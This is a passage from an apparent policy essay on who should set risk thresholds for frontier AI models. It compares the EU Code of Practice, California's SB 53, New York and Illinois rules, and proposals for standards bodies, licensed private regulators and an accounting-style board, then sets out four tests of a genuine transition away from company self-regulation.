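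The European Union has taken over more of the decision. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign still define their own risk tiers and explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but they must all assess four dangers named in the Code, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

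### A year of the California law

In *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and their colleagues assessed California's SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment, about a year after the law passed. They describe the law as a response to a dilemma. If governments act before they understand the risks, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, people may get hurt. The law is supposed to produce the missing evidence by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

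Singer and colleagues write mostly about how to implement the law well, because many important choices are still open. California has not yet decided, for example, how detailed frameworks should be or how officials should sort incident reports. Singer and colleagues think the state must strengthen its ability to evaluate models, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They call the law a critical first step and say more should follow.

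On this account, California has trusted developers more than it has verified their compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would have to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found the law only partly or vaguely in line with the ten governance principles it tested.

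It is too early to call the experiment a failure, since the state's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers aren't due until January 2027. But those reports will combine and anonymise the cases, so the public may learn, for example, that five serious incidents occurred but not which companies were responsible. The companies' summaries of risks from internal use are also exempt from public records requests. Officials could therefore learn a great deal while voters have little basis for deciding whether to keep trusting the companies.

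Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the Carnegie report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who was on its advisory group, has joined OpenAI. The report discloses both moves, and they don't discredit it. The moves show how small the pool of experts is, and a state that wants to verify companies' claims has to recruit from that same pool.

California is already adding to the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a September executive order asking officials to study mandatory verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown powers. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports on the proposed Assure Act, which would make outside auditors part of the law and cover more companies. Moses points out that nothing yet sets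 a substantive standard that a model must meet before release. American law has moved from voluntary frameworks to compulsory ones and is moving toward audited ones, but the companies have written the thresholds at every stage.

### Who would write the threshold instead

Several proposals would give the job to someone else, or at least to more than one company.

| Proposal | Who would write the threshold | What would make a developer obey |
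| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry standards body | The body | Membership rules, if the law made developers join |
| Shared thresholds | Developers together | Not yet specified |
| Licensed private regulators | Government sets the goal, and regulators work out how to measure it | The regulator, whose licence the government can withdraw |
| Opt-in certification | A private body that government has authorised | Protection from some lawsuits |
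| The accounting model | An independent board | A government agency |

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Its authority would depend largely on how closely it copied FINRA. Brokers must join FINRA to deal with the public, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules. Without those features, an AI body would be a voluntary association that its members could leave.

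The SEC's role also matters under the Constitution. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, because Congress had given public power to private competitors. Four years later the Court upheld a law under which the industry proposed prices and a government agency made the final decision. If Congress wanted a private AI standards body's rules to bind every developer, it would probably have to give a government agency authority over that body.

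*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a proposal OpenAI made on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds, and at each one they would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building anything more capable. They could measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. This could ease the fear that a company that acts carefully only hands the lead to a careless one. But OpenAI left open where the first threshold lies and what would count as passing. An agreement would also need to name someone to review the evidence and order a pause. Otherwise the companies would still make these decisions, though together rather than separately, and all of them profit from releasing models.

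Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, propose regulatory markets. A government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk. Private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve it, and each developer would have to hire one. This addresses the speed problem because private regulators can change their tests quickly. It also lets elected officials decide how much risk to accept, which is the choice that matters most for consent. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress that uses part of the idea. The federal government would license private auditors, and large developers would have to hire them.

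Competition could also reward leniency, as it did among the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to withdraw licences from regulators that fail to achieve the required outcomes. But when catastrophes are rare, a lax regulator and a strict one would usually both have clean records, so the government would struggle to tell them apart, as in the earlier example. It would have to inspect their methods, which takes some of the expertise the scheme was meant to spare it. Assigning regulators to developers at random would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

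Ball also wants competing private bodies, but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that met a higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits when customers misused their models. Companies that would fight a compulsory scheme might accept this one. However, it would take away a protection that victims currently have, so a lenient body would leave the public worse off than no body at all. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, and much would depend on how well they worked.

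Gallagher prefers the way the United States handles company accounts. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules, companies apply them, auditors check the results, and the SEC oversees the system. Gallagher agrees with Ball that politicians shouldn't write technical standards, but argues that the companies shouldn't either.

American accounting went through a transition like the one that defenders of self-setting promise for AI. Until 1973, a committee of the accountants' professional body wrote the standards, and its members kept their jobs at accounting firms and other employers. A review concluded that this arrangement wasn't independent enough, and within about a year the committee was replaced by a full-time board whose members had to cut ties with their former employers. The SEC had held the legal power to set the standards all along, which made it much easier to change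 who wrote them.

Independence didn't protect the Financial Accounting Standards Board from politics. In the early 1990s it proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as an expense, which would have lowered reported profits. Technology companies lobbied hard against the plan, and in 1994 the Senate passed a resolution opposing it by 88 votes to 9. The board gave in and required only that companies disclose the cost of the options. It didn't make them count it as an expense until 2004, after the accounting scandals. An independent board for AI thresholds could expect at least as much pressure, but companies would have to lobby against a published proposal, which would be an improvement on today's arrangement.

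### How to recognise a real transition

Calling an arrangement temporary costs a company nothing. Four features would make the claim believable.

The first is a date on which the companies' own thresholds stop being enough. A date alone isn't much use because legislators can postpone it, but they would have to postpone it in public. Without a date, the companies never have to explain why the transition is taking so long.

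A named successor with staff and a budget also has to exist. New York's new office is the nearest American example. It will charge large developers for its costs, which gives it steadier funding than an annual appropriation might, and it can ask for more information as it learns. But its rulemaking powers don't explicitly include setting thresholds.

If governments can't set thresholds yet because they know too little, developers should be giving them the data they need to learn. Whether developers do so is a direct test of the argument from expertise. Summaries of finished risk assessments won't teach governments very well. Whoever takes over setting the thresholds would need the underlying test results, including analyses that contradicted the assessments' conclusions and cases in which a model turned out to be more capable than the company first thought.

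Finally, someone outside the company needs the power to overrule it, by lowering a threshold, declaring that a model has crossed it, or rejecting the safeguards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. Among other things, she wants companies to have a duty to fix the problems testers find.

| | Date | Named successor | Data handed over | Power to overrule |
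| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | None | None | Incident reports and summaries | None before release |
| New York | None | An office, but without a stated power over thresholds | The same, and the office can ask for more | None before release |
| Illinois | 2028, for audits only | None | Unredacted material, to the auditor | None for the auditor |
| European Union | None | The Commission could become one | Frameworks and reports on each model | Yes |

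The White House Accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors but none for companies to stop setting their own thresholds. By these tests, the European Union has the strongest claim to be in transition, because companies still write the first draft but a public body can already overrule them. The American states have started to collect information, which could be the start of a transition, but none has committed to completing one.

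A legislature worried about taking over too soon could begin with a trial period. For a year or two, the regulator would make its own non-binding determination for each new model and publish it alongside the company's. Suppose they agreed on 18 of 20 models. Before the regulator's decisions became binding, the two disagreements would show everyone whether the regulator had missed something technical or the company had judged itself too leniently.

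It would also help to decide in advance what happens if the successor isn't ready by the date. Companies gain from every delay if they keep setting their own thresholds in the meantime, whereas a strict default threshold would give them a reason to share data and help the new body succeed. Japan's reactor owners had a similar reason to produce evidence once their plants had to stay shut until the regulator approved them. The default could be badly wrong and block harmless models for years, but a legislature could limit the damage by exempting any model that an independent body has tested and found safe.
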